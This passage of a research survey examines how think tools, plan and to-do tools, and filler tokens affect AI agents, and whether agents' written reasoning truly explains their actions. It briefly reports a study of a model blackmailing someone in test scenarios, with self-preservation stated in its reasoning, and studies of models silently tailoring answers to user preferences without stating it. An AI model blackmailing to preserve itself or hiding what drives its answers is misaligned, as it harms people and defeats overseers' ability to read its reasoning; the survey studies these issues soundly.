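Anthropic later divided the work among four tools. `TaskCreate` adds an item, `TaskUpdate` changes its status, `TaskList` returns the whole list, and `TaskGet` returns a single item. The model can still read the list after the harness condenses the conversation, so together the tools are a form of memory, like Docker's think tool.

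Sending the complete list is still common elsewhere. The draft Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to the programs that display their work, requires the agent to send every item with each update. The receiving program replaces the old list without checking which items have changed.

### Plans that the harness shows again

The to-do tool in *CP-Agent* (Szeider, 2025) relies on the conversation history alone. The agent can write a list but has no tool for reading it. It doesn't need one because the harness never condenses the history, so every earlier list stays visible.

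Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness that does more. It stores the latest list and adds it to the model's input before each step. The model's input at step $t$ is then no longer the context $c_t$ alone but

$$(c_t, i, p_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the latest list the agent has submitted and $i$ is a fixed reminder. The reminder asks the agent to keep exactly one task in progress and to mark each task completed as soon as it is done. The harness replaces this addition at every step instead of letting copies pile up in the history.

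A redisplayed list is always near the end of the input, however long ago the agent wrote it. The current version also appears on its own, whereas a long history may contain a dozen outdated ones. The list remains available even if the harness condenses the part of the conversation that contained the original call. Such a tool isn't trace-only, because the harness stores the list outside the conversation and adds it to the model's later input.

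Some evidence suggests that repeating text can help even when the text isn't a plan. One of the harnesses that Gao and colleagues pruned, JIT agentfold, runs a shopping agent and repeats the original task in every prompt. When they removed this repetition, the agent's average match with the correct shopping cart was 67.2%, compared with about 72% for a typical version of the harness (one-sided p = 0.023). But they tested 23 parts of this harness, so about one p-value below 0.05 should occur by chance.

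### A planning scaffold tested with four models

Fan and colleagues tested their planning scaffold on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The agents ran on Mistral-Medium-3.5 and three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3. Each agent attempted each task once, with at most 300 steps.

The scaffold has four parts. Instructions in the system prompt require the agent to plan before doing anything else on tasks of about three steps or more. A reminder repeats the instruction until a plan exists. The agent submits its plan through a tool, also called `update_plan`, and the harness then shows the plan before every step. In the comparison condition, Fan and colleagues removed all four parts and left the rest of the harness unchanged.

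The table gives the success rate and the average cost per task, first without the scaffold and then with it.

| Model | SWE-bench: success | SWE-bench: cost | Terminal-Bench: success | Terminal-Bench: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% → 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 | 9.0% → 13.5% | $0.08 → $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% → 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 | 28.1% → 28.1% | $0.38 → $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% → 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 | 46.1% → 44.9% | $2.52 → $2.43 |
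| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% → 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 | 39.3% → 37.1% | $3.71 → $2.22 |

The smallest model solved 58 more SWE-bench problems with the scaffold, the only difference in success that passed the researchers' significance test. The other differences could all be due to chance, since their standard errors are up to about 3 points on SWE-bench and about 7.5 points on Terminal-Bench.

Planning may slightly lower the larger models' success on SWE-bench. Fan and colleagues also ran the planning agents with three other ways of shortening long histories, which made little difference with a context window this large. For each of the three larger models, the agent without planning scored higher than all four planning agents. If neither planning nor the method of shortening affected scores, this would happen by chance for all three models about once in 125 times. But Fan and colleagues didn't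 set out to make this comparison, and the pattern doesn't appear on Terminal-Bench.

#### What changed in the agents' work

Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step the agents took as finding the relevant code, reproducing the problem, fixing it, verifying the fix or something else. Its labels agreed with human labels about 94% of the time on a sample of 200 runs.

Without the scaffold, the 30B model usually stopped early. Its median SWE-bench run lasted 5 steps, and 68.6% of runs ended before it had edited any code. With the scaffold, the median run lasted 40 steps and 27.8% ended without an edit. The share of runs that never got past looking for the relevant code fell from 58.4% to 10.4%.

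The whole gain seems to come from this persistence. Among runs that reached an edit, the model solved about 43% of the problems without the scaffold and 35% with it. These rates give no sign that planning improved the edits, but the drop doesn't show that planning made them worse, because the additional runs that reached an edit probably involved harder problems.

Planning didn't have the same effect on the 120B model, and clearly didn't keep it working longer before it stopped. The model ended 24.4% of its runs without an edit when it used the planning scaffold and 15.6% when it didn't. The true difference is probably smaller, because the rate was between 16.6% and 21.6% for the planning agents that handled long histories differently.

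The two strongest models nearly always edited some code, with or without a plan, and planning mainly reduced how much they checked afterwards. The median run fell from 108 to 74 steps for Nemotron-3 550B and from 68 to 53 for Mistral-Medium-3.5, and the average cost on SWE-bench fell by 30% and 32% respectively. Fan and colleagues conclude that planning helped these models stop once they had done enough. A task list could plausibly have this effect because it shows when the last item is complete.

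On Terminal-Bench, planning cut costs by about 40% for Mistral-Medium-3.5, about 26% for the 120B model, and only about 4% for the 550B model. It raised costs by 75% for the 30B model, because runs that would otherwise have ended early kept going.

These results don't show what recording a plan does by itself. The 30B model may have kept going because it saw a list of unfinished work before every step, or because the prompt told it to work through its tasks. A fixed reminder to continue until it had edited the code might have worked equally well without a plan. Fan and colleagues attribute their result to the whole scaffold, and they tested only one version of it.

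### A to-do list that stays in the history

Szeider's experiment is closer to a test of recording alone. CP-Agent turns a puzzle or scheduling problem described in ordinary language into a constraint program, which lists the rules a solution must satisfy so that a solver can search for one. The agent writes Python code, runs it and revises it based on the results.

The optional `todo_write` tool takes the full task list. Every item has a number, a description, a status and a priority, and only one item can be in progress. Szeider tested the tool with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than the agent's usual Claude Sonnet 4.5, to make differences easier to see. The test used 20 easy and 20 hard problems, each run three times per condition.

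On the easy problems, the agent succeeded in 59 of 60 runs without the tool and in all 60 with it. Average token use rose by 191%, from about 15,000 to 44,000, and average time rose from 18 to 38 seconds. These tasks take only a few steps, and each list update sends the conversation to the model again, so a few updates can triple the token count.

On the hard problems, successes fell from 52 to 45 out of 60, and average token use rose by about 40%. The result changed on eight problems:

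| Hard problem | Successes without the tool | Successes with it | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball schedule | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 752,000 | 181,000 |
| Crew assignment | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 80,000 | 137,000 |
| Wolf, goat and cabbage | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 62,000 | 286,000 |
| Letters standing for digits | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 43,000 | 297,000 |
| Mario | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 243,000 | 291,000 |
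| Crossfigure puzzle | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1,986,000 | 1,592,000 |
| Sports schedule | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 112,000 | 712,000 |
| Progressive party | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 201,000 | 730,000 |

Szeider mentions three problems that got worse, evidently the three that fell to zero. Two others lost one run each.

Szeider suggests that the list gives structure to long problem-solving but can also distract the agent. Distraction could explain the result on the river-crossing puzzle, in which a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage. With the tool, the agent used more than four times as many tokens and failed every time. Distraction explains the basketball schedule less well, because there the agent used only a quarter as many tokens with the tool and also failed every time. It may have stopped too soon. If a completed list encourages an agent to stop, as it may have done with the strongest coding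 models, it could do harm when the work isn't finished.

The loss of 7 runs is 11.7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4 points on these 20 problems, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain all of it. As an estimate for hard problems in general, the loss has a standard error of about 10 points, because three problems account for most of it. The baseline score may also have been high by chance, since the same model solved the basketball problem in only one run out of three in another of Szeider's experiments, apparently without the tool.

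This test doesn't show that to-do lists hurt performance on hard problems, but it gives no reason to expect them to help, and they were expensive. Szeider now leaves the tool off by default.

### Removing plans from larger harnesses

Besides the think tool, Gao and colleagues removed OpenHands's task tracker, which lists tasks and their status. The agent then answered 56% of the 50 GAIA questions, compared with 60% for the median of all the reduced versions (one-sided p = 0.161). These figures imply that removing the tracker lost three correct answers and gained one. The standard error is about 4 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 4.

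The agent used about 516,000 tokens per question without the tracker, compared with 487,000 for a typical reduced version. The difference is in the same direction as the savings Fan and colleagues found for strong models, but it could be chance (p = 0.089).

Gao and colleagues later cut the harness down in steps. In one step they removed the tracker together with advice on handling files and the software that summarizes long histories, and successes fell from 60 to 53 out of 180 attempts. Successes then rose to 63 after the researchers removed three more parts, so changes of this size are weak evidence about the effect of any one part.

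The shopping agent gives slightly better evidence about when a plan matters. Its harness has the model write a plan at the start and review and update it every eight steps. The agent's average match with the correct cart was 73.7% without the initial plan, which was no worse than usual, and 68.0% without the regular reviews (p = 0.028). On 30 other tasks, removing only the initial plan changed the match from 75.8% to 77.7% and reduced token use by 14%.

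Keeping a plan up to date may therefore matter more than having one at the start. But an agent without the initial plan probably still got one at its first review, so this comparison doesn't show how an agent would do without any plan. The p-value for the reviews also comes from the same set of 23 tests as the p-value for repeating the task.

In some systems, another model does the planning. *TodoEvolve* (2026) trains a separate model to design a planning system for each task, and this system then directs the agent. The method improved an existing agent framework by up to 16.37% on GAIA. Since the directions come from outside the agent, this gain doesn't measure how much an agent benefits from writing down its own plan.

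### Recording the reasons for a decision

A plan lists what the agent intends to do, but not necessarily why. A decision log would also record the alternatives the agent considered and why it chose one. Many steps later, this could keep the agent from reopening a settled question or undoing a change whose purpose is no longer visible.

Codex's plan tool has a small version of this in its `explanation` field. The agent is supposed to fill it in when the plan changes, and the user sees it as a note above the steps. The field is optional, and the agent has no instructions to give reasons when it writes its first plan or completes a step. In the earlier example, the agent would explain why it added another file, but not why it chose one fix over another.

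A developer could get a fuller account of the agent's reasons from a think tool such as Anthropic's coding version, which asks the agent to compare possible fixes. But the reasons would be scattered through the history, so they would be less orderly than a log.

The experiments on plan tools don't settle whether recording reasons helps, because neither Fan and colleagues' tool nor Szeider's has a field for reasons.

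### Why developers now switch plan tools off

Claude Code now provides its task-tracking tools by default only on Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. According to Anthropic, newer models "track multi-step work without a written todo list". Anthropic advises developers to turn the tools on for newer models only when an application needs to read the tool calls, for example to show a user the agent's progress.

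OpenAI made Codex's plan tool optional on 31 August 2026, according to *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In* (2026), an article on an independent website about Codex. The main reason it gives is that when developers connected Codex to project-management services such as Linear and Jira, the model confused the two task lists, sometimes updating its own plan, sometimes the outside service and sometimes both. It also says that in automated runs the agent used tokens to update a plan nobody was reading.

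By then, Codex also used the plan when condensing a long conversation, so that the agent wouldn't repeat finished steps. The article therefore still recommends the tool for long interactive sessions in which no other system tracks the work.

The new defaults are consistent with Fan and colleagues' finding that stronger models solve about as many problems without a plan. But the same experiment suggests that turning planning off could make some of those models more expensive to run, because they would spend longer checking finished work. Anthropic gives no figures on whether its newer models do this.

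## Why a tool that returns nothing could change behaviour

In the airline conversation with Olivia Martin, the agent wrote three sentences about her baggage allowance, received an acknowledgement, and then added the bag at no charge. If the thought made a difference, it could have done so for at least five reasons. Writing it gave the model more computation before it acted. The model wrote it after the lookups, when the facts it needed were in the context. The thought's conclusion stayed in the context for later steps. The tool's description or the prompt may have specified what to check. The call also added a turn between the lookups and the change to her reservation.

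Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different advice. If the instructions cause the change in behaviour, a developer can put them in the prompt and leave out the tool. If the extra computation causes it, the wording of the thought hardly matters.

### More computation before acting

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and at each layer it can draw on what it computed for earlier tokens. Extra tokens therefore let it compute more intermediate results, even when the tokens mean nothing. If this is how a think tool works, filling the thought with dots should help as much as writing a real thought of the same length.

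*Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) built the idea into training by adding a "pause" token. A model that has read K tokens normally computes K vectors per layer before it produces the next token, and with ten pauses it computes K + 10. Small models improved on a range of benchmarks when the researchers included pauses from the start of training, but adding them only during fine-tuning gave mixed results.

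Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) found in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that transformers, the type of network behind language models, could solve two hard algorithmic tasks with a row of dots in place of written steps, but failed without any intermediate tokens. The transformers needed special training to use the dots. The models in the 2022 chain-of-thought experiments had no such training and gained nothing from them.

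Newer models can use meaningless text to answer better without such training. Greenblatt (2025) tested this in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* by making models answer math problems immediately, but with the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer. Claude Opus 4.5's score on 907 competition problems rose from 45.2% to 51.0%, and placeholder Latin text worked equally well.

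*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined the internal state of two open models at these filler positions. With filler after the question, DeepSeek V3's score on small systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%. The researchers could read the intermediate values of the calculation from the model's internal state at the filler positions. Copying that state from one problem into another made the first problem's answer much more likely, so the model was doing computation there that affected its answer.

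Meaningful text helps far more than filler, however. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of Greenblatt's competition problems with up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, though the filler was much shorter, so the comparison isn't equal. Wang and Reid (2026) matched the lengths in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* They gave six models a short reasoning trace for each problem, either alone or padded with fluent text that contained no reasoning. The padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 percentage points. A more detailed trace of about the same length as the padded one improved accuracy over the padded trace by 2 to 25 points.

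In a second test, Wang and Reid compared shorter and longer solutions that the same model wrote for the same problem, following the same plan. For 13 reasoning models, the longer solution was no more likely to be right. Where the longer solution did better, the extra text more often contained checks, while restating or elaborating made no difference. This fits Anthropic's airline prompt, which asks the model to check its planned action against the rules.

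The model also uses written reasoning differently from filler. Brauer and colleagues found that, with filler, the model spread its ordinary single-pass calculation over more positions. With written reasoning, each intermediate value appeared in the model's internal state just before the model wrote it down. An agent calculating Olivia's fee can therefore work out her membership tier first, then the allowance, then the number of free bags left.

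Filler is also unreliable. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models using a count from 1 to 100 as filler. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on four-digit multiplication but nothing on multi-step arithmetic. In one setting with Qwen3-235B, the gain remained even when the researchers prevented the filler from drawing on the question, so work done on the question during the filler can't explain it. They suggest that the filler may have shifted the model's attention or the positions of the other tokens. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), more than 64 padding tokens severely lowered the scores of all but one model.

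Meaningless tokens may do more in models that learn to use them. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes models trained to reason in special tokens that aren't words. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) argues that reasoning text can improve a model's answers even when it doesn't mean the same thing to the model as to a human reader. But a think tool has to work with what a model has already learned, so the length-matched test is the better guide. It suggests that extra computation contributes little compared with the content of the text.

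### Thinking after the results arrive

Brauer and colleagues found that filler helped when placed after the question but not before it. Similarly, a thought written before a lookup can't draw on its result.

Anthropic itself attributed the tool's effect to when the model thinks. If that explanation is right, a thought just after a lookup should help more than an equally long one just before it. The tool should also add little to models that already reason between tool calls, which is what developers' current advice assumes.

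Enforced thinking, which puts a thought after every tool result, lowered the average score in τ-bench's retail domain, so good timing alone isn't enough to improve performance.

### A conclusion that stays in the context

Once the agent has written that the bag is free, it can read that conclusion in later steps instead of deriving it again from the customer's profile, the reservation and the policy. This should help most in long tasks, where the relevant facts are far apart. If the agent does rely on the written thought, deleting it after the agent's next action should make later steps worse.

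Rozanov and Rei (2024) tested something close to this in *StateAct*, where agents restated the goal (for example, putting a clean tomato in the fridge) before every action. In the household game ALFWorld, where a task can take 50 steps, restating the goal raised the average score of five models by 5 to 12 points, regardless of what else the agents wrote. In a simulated online shop with at most 15 steps, it helped in two of four comparisons and hurt in the other two. But in a crafting game with up to 40 steps, it helped in only one of four comparisons, so task length can't fully explain the results.

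A restated goal also stays recent, as does a plan that the harness redisplays, whereas a think call moves further back as the conversation grows. Experiments that kept built-in reasoning from earlier turns are closer to the think tool in this respect. Keeping that reasoning helped several models that use tools, although some of them had been trained with it kept.

### The instructions that come with the tool

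A think tool usually comes with a description of when to use it, and sometimes with worked examples. If this text causes the improvement, it should also help without the tool. Anthropic's largest gain came from combining the tool with a detailed prompt, and the company reported no result for the prompt alone. It also found smaller gains from the tool without a special prompt, and elaborate instructions can't explain those.

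An instruction can make a model reason without any tool. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) turned off the built-in reasoning of six models, or set it to the minimum where it couldn't be turned off. Adding "Think step by step" to the prompt often brought visible reasoning back to nearly its usual level. The main exception was GPT-5.4 on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

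Worked examples can change the effect of added text even when that text is meaningless. In Baherwani and colleagues' multiplication test, the types of filler that hurt Qwen3-235B most without examples gave the best results with five or ten examples. Researchers who change the examples and the tool together could therefore miss an interaction between them.

Many comparisons of agents also change several things at once. *When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?* (Ghoshal and Al-Bustami, 2026) compared GPT-4o's direct answers to questions about events with those of an agent that made a plan and searched a database. Accuracy rose from 47.5% to 67.5% with the agent, but no agent planned without searching, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of planning.

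### An extra turn before an irreversible action

After the harness acknowledges a call to the think tool, the agent has to choose its next action again. An agent that was about to cancel an order might look up the order's contents or ask the customer a question instead. The delay itself can't help, because the model computes nothing while it waits and so, unlike a person who pauses, gets no time for second thoughts.

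If this second choice explains the effect, an empty think call should work as well as a full one. The benefit should also be concentrated in tasks where an action can't be undone.

The existing results count against this as the main explanation. Enforced thinking guaranteed an extra turn before every change to the shop's database, yet four of the five models did worse there. Removing the think tool also hurt the puzzle-solving agent, even though its mistakes could not cancel a customer's order. An airline agent did improve when a helper model inserted reminders before database changes, but the reminders contained the relevant rules, so the gain may have had nothing to do with the pause.

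### How a thought can do harm

A thought may add nothing useful. In *ToolSearcher*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to search a collection of about 16,000 tools and pick the ones a request needs. In one version, the model wrote a thought before each search, both in training and in the test. The table gives the results in percent, first without thoughts and then with them. F1 combines the measures in the two columns that follow it.

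| Model | F1 | Chosen tools that were right | Needed tools that it chose | Exactly the right set | F1 on the hardest requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.3 → 46.2 | 53.4 → 44.6 | 51.1 → 52.6 | 27.8 → 22.6 | 29.4 → 30.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.1 → 49.6 | 54.6 → 51.7 | 52.7 → 49.1 | 31.6 → 33.1 | 28.4 → 32.7 |

Dai and colleagues observed that the thoughts often paraphrased the request instead of planning the search. They attribute this to training that rewarded finding the right tools but not reasoning well. With thoughts, the larger model still found the tools it needed but added more wrong ones. Both models did slightly better with thoughts on the hardest requests, where planning should be most useful. The paper gives no error margins, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

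Three general-purpose models also did worse on this task with built-in reasoning switched on. Qwen3.6-27B's F1 score fell the most, from 46.1% to 26.8%. Dai and colleagues suggest that reasoning without training for the task can steer the search away from the functions a request needs.

Repeating a request can help. When Greenblatt stated each competition problem five times, Opus 4.5 gained as much as it did from filler, and weaker models generally gained more than they did from filler. However, the models weren't allowed to reason in words, and the repetitions were exact copies, whereas a paraphrase can leave out or change a detail.

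*StateAct* gives an older example of thoughts that hurt. These are the average scores of the five models in the online shop:

| What the agent wrote before each action | Without thoughts | With thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Its current state | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| The goal | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| The goal and its current state | 0.29 | 0.28 |

In the shopping task, thoughts raised the score of the agent that wrote nothing else but lowered the score in the other three pairings, the last by a negligible amount. Rozanov and Rei suspect that the shop's pages already contained so much text that adding more confused the models. In the household game, thoughts raised the score in all four pairings.

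The agent may also commit to a wrong reading too early and base several actions on it. Rozanov and Rei compared one agent's written record of its location and belongings with what had happened in the household game. The record was right 88% of the time, and the errors stayed in the context with the correct entries.

Lei and colleagues produced an extreme form of early commitment by making four models begin their response with "The answer is". On open-ended math problems, the accuracy of the first answer fell from 83.8% to 32.8%. Some models then reasoned and revised their answer. An agent can likewise revise a thought if it hasn't yet acted on it.

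Long contexts can also do harm. The Qwen3-4B model that Dai and colleagues trained did slightly better when each search returned 20 tool descriptions instead of 5, but its F1 fell to 41.2% with 40. The extra descriptions may have distracted it, and the harness's limit on the length of search results may also have cut some of them off. In Greenblatt's arithmetic test, counting to 1,000 lowered GPT-4.1's score from 15.8% to 11.0%. One short thought adds much less text than this, but thoughts before every step of a long task add up.

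### Why "no thinking" controls can leak

To measure what thinking adds, an experiment needs a comparison agent that doesn't think. Developers often create one by switching off built-in reasoning, but the model may then reason in its ordinary output. Lei and colleagues measured how often this happens on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. They used GPT-5.5 to label whether the text before each answer contained an actual reasoning step, without telling it which model had written the text or under what instructions. Its labels matched human labels 98.8% of the time on average.

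| Type of question | Responses with visible reasoning, thinking switched off | Same, plus an instruction to answer without any reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended | 99.69% | 62.00% |

The form of answer a question calls for can affect how often a model reasons visibly, even when the underlying problem stays the same. Lei and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on multiple-choice math questions and on two rewritten versions of them. The model reasoned visibly in 87% of responses to the originals, 37% when it only had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, and 90% when it had to produce the answer itself.

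None of these questions involved tools, but an agent filling in an order number, a list of items and a payment method is producing an open-ended answer, so leaks seem likely there too. If a comparison agent can reason elsewhere, as the puzzle-solving agent could when it submitted a program, the experiment measures only what the think tool adds to that reasoning. That result helps a developer decide whether to include the tool, but it understates the effect of thinking.

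Suppressing the reasoning more forcefully can reduce accuracy. On the open-ended questions, the strict instruction lowered it by about 15 points across five models. A think tool would look good compared with an agent weakened in this way. It is safer to let the comparison agent write normally and report how often it reasons, as measured by the same kind of judge.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

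Such an experiment needs two parts. In the first, the same model attempts the same tasks under four conditions: with neither the tool nor the special prompt, with the prompt alone, with the tool alone, and with both. The prompt-only agent gets the same rules and examples as the agent with both, but writes its checks in ordinary text. All four agents have the same limit on output tokens.

The second part changes the thought itself. The harness saves the conversation at the point where the agent has received a tool result and written a thought about it. It then continues from that point several times, each time with one of these versions:

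- the real thought
- the same words in random order
- blank filler of the same length, such as a row of dots
- an empty call
- the real thought, which the harness replaces with filler after the agent's next action

Every version except the empty call has the same number of tokens. To test timing, the harness also goes back to before the lookup and has the agent write a thought of the same length there instead.

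| Result | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| Blank filler does as well as the real thought, and both beat the empty call | More computation |
| A thought after the lookup beats one of the same length before it | Timing |
| Later steps get worse once the harness has deleted the thought | Persistence |
| The prompt alone does as well as the prompt with the tool | The instructions |
| The empty call does as well as the real thought | The extra turn |
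| The shuffled thought does as well as the real one, and both beat filler | A reminder of the facts, without the reasoning |
| The real thought beats the shuffled, blank and empty versions | The content of the reasoning |

The shuffled version needs careful interpretation because a jumbled thought about Olivia's bag still contains "silver", "economy" and "free", which may point the model to the right facts. Shuffling can also lower scores by itself. In one of Brauer and colleagues' tests, scores were about 10 points lower with scrambled filler than with filler in its normal order. A fair test would therefore include scrambled filler too.

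Text the model didn't write may also disrupt its reasoning. In a pilot by Wang and Reid, models rejected the first token of all 335 rewritten reasoning traces, even when the same model had written the trace from a different prompt. One remedy is to have the agent write the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues got Kimi K2.5 to do this in 71% of attempts, and its accuracy on systems of equations still rose from 28.7% to as much as 45.8%.

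The experiment would also need more runs than earlier ones. Anthropic's 3-point gain in the shop had a standard error of 1.7 points with five attempts per task. Reducing that error to 1 point would take about 14 attempts at each of the 115 tasks in every condition.

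## Whether the recorded reasoning matches what the agent does

A developer who reads a think call and the action that follows may assume that the recorded reason explains the action. That would require that the agent wrote the reason, that the reason influenced the action, and that the reason is a true and sufficient account of why the agent acted.

A reader can tell from the log alone only that the agent wrote the reason. The agent reasoned that Olivia Martin's bag was free because she was a silver member, then entered zero as the number of bags to charge for. The thought influenced that number only if the agent would have been more likely to enter a different one without it, which a reader can't determine from the conversation.

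A recorded thought can influence what the agent does and still omit what led the agent to write it. Suppose Olivia had mentioned that she never pays for bags, and that this remark would have led the agent to write the same thought whatever her tier. The thought could still have led to the zero, but the log would not include her remark.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on, and valid when the reasoning is sound. A trace can therefore be faithful even when the reasoning is wrong. If an agent misread "silver" as "gold" and applied the gold allowance, a faithful trace would record the mistake, and a developer would need that record to find it.

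### The argument that a log makes an agent easier to check

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent's action depends on what it wrote.
2. The agent writes down the considerations that mattered.
3. The agent carries out the plans it records.
4. A reader can find errors in the text.

Each premise has some support and some evidence against it. None of the studies below isolates text from a think tool. Most tested built-in reasoning or reasoning that a prompt asked for, so it is untested whether their results transfer to think calls. (The experiment that inserted private thoughts into an agent's replies did use think calls, but it tested what the customer needed to hear.)

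### Changing the thought and watching the action

To find out whether an action depends on a thought, researchers change the thought and hold everything else fixed, as in the experiment proposed above. With $c$ for the context, $x$ for the thought, $x'$ for the changed version and $a$ for the action, they compare

$$P(a \mid c, x) \quad \text{with} \quad P(a \mid c, x')$$

The changed version can be filler, an empty call, an edited copy of the thought, or a thought from another conversation. In Olivia's case, an experimenter could go back to just before the booking change, insert a thought that concludes the bag costs extra, and see whether the agent charges her. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) explains that observed traces can show whether reasoning and action agree, but only an intervention can establish that the action depends on the reasoning.

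Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, ran a series of such tests on an agent that manages files. The agent has to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. A background job keeps locking and unlocking files. It reports which file it changed, but not whether that file is now locked, so the agent has to work this out from the history. The models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, used built-in reasoning.

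The researchers varied the text just before the agent's command in 400 saved situations per model. The table shows the share of move or delete attempts that targeted a locked file.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 40.4% |
| Dots, as long as the model's own reasoning | 46.6% | 39.6% |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 82.1% | 40.0% |
| A correct table of every file's state | 31.7% | 15.6% |
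| The model's own reasoning | 5.8% | 4.3% |

Each percentage comes from 25 to 128 attempts, so the smaller differences are uncertain. But the model's own reasoning clearly helped, while dots of the same length did not. A correct table listing the locked files helped less than the reasoning, so the reasoning apparently also helped the model connect those facts to a permitted action.

Mouseli and Moayedi then built pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file had started out locked. Neither model moved the locked file when using its own reasoning. When the researchers inserted reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, about as often as when the file really was unlocked. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar tendency in text-based grid worlds, where actions followed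 the beginnings of reasoning transplanted from other decisions.

Editing only the statements about the lock changed the move in just one pair. The models seem to have followed the conclusion and plan in the text instead of working them out again from the stated facts. If think calls work the same way, changing "silver" to "regular" in Olivia's thought might have no effect as long as the thought still concluded that the bag was free.

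Models also differed in how much they depended on the reasoning. In a harder version, the file's lock switched once after the start. Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning, but Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in only 12 of 303 pairs when given swapped reasoning, compared with 7 when given its own.

One part of the experiment comes closer to a think tool, because the agents often included short notes in their replies, and these notes stayed in the context as a think call does. Sometimes a note correctly recorded that a file was unlocked, and a later event then locked it. The outdated note could still influence what the agent did. When Qwen3-8B acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 such cases with the notes in its context and in 10 of 75 without them. With both the notes and fresh reasoning, it did so in 21 of 75.

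#### Why an unchanged action is hard to interpret

Other experiments appear to show that written reasoning has little effect on an agent's answers. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) prompted a GPT-4o agent to reason, reversed the first step of that reasoning and let the agent continue. The final answer stayed essentially the same on 92% of general-knowledge questions, 96% of science questions and 20% of math questions. Khanzadeh concludes that much of the reasoning is "Reasoning Theater".

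But the agent could notice the planted error and correct it in the next step, and it often did. When it did, its later reasoning may still have determined the answer. The sample is also unclear, since the paper describes 500 questions but bases its overall result on 30 traces. The gap between math and the other subjects is more informative. A model can often recall a fact regardless of what it has written, but it may need the written steps for a calculation. Working out a fee from a policy and a reservation is probably more like the math questions.

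*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) illustrates the same difficulty with 400 choices between two actions in the household game ALFWorld. When the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong rationale, the original model chose the action the rationale supported in 81.75% of cases. After training in judging actions, the model did so in 28.25%. The trained model's reasoning still mattered, because its accuracy fell from 86.50% to 80.75% when it had to choose without reasoning. A model can therefore resist a planted rationale because it judges actions well.

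The result also depends on how researchers change the text. Deleting reasoning disrupts the format as well as the content, so *Why2Speak* (2026) compares deletion with replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. In its tests, content had a measurable but modest effect on decisions. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting a single step often has no effect, because the model can recover the answer from the other steps.

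*Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) reports that inserting text the model didn't write into its reasoning has small and unstable effects. The alternative is *resampling*, in which the model writes many versions of its reasoning from the same point. Researchers then compare what the model does after versions that contain a given reason with what it does after versions that don't. A developer could do this with a think call by having the agent regenerate the thought a few dozen times.

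### What the reasoning leaves out

Resampling can show that a stated reason had little influence on what a model did. Macar used it on test scenarios in which a model blackmails someone, and found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had only a small effect on whether it resorted to blackmail. Someone reading that reasoning would probably have thought self-preservation was the motive.

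A consideration can also influence an answer without appearing in the reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models with built-in reasoning a question along with evidence of the user's preferences, such as political leanings. The evidence was worded identically whether it appeared in the user's message or in a tool result. Another model then judged whether the answer followed the preference and whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to it.

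Let $f$ be the share of answers that followed the preference, and $v$ the share of those whose reasoning stated the decision. The share that followed it silently is then

$$u = f(1 - v)$$

If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those state it, 20% of all answers follow it without stating it. For every model, $v$ was lower and $u$ was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the preference came from a tool.

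This matters for think tools because their main use is to reason about tool results. Instructing models to disclose more may not be enough. When Gema and colleagues told the models to give the source of each piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer, the difference in $u$ shrank for seven models but grew for four. Their test is limited because it measures what the reasoning states without establishing what caused the answer, and because its questions called for opinions, whereas refunds and baggage fees follow written rules.

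#### Decisions that precede the reasoning

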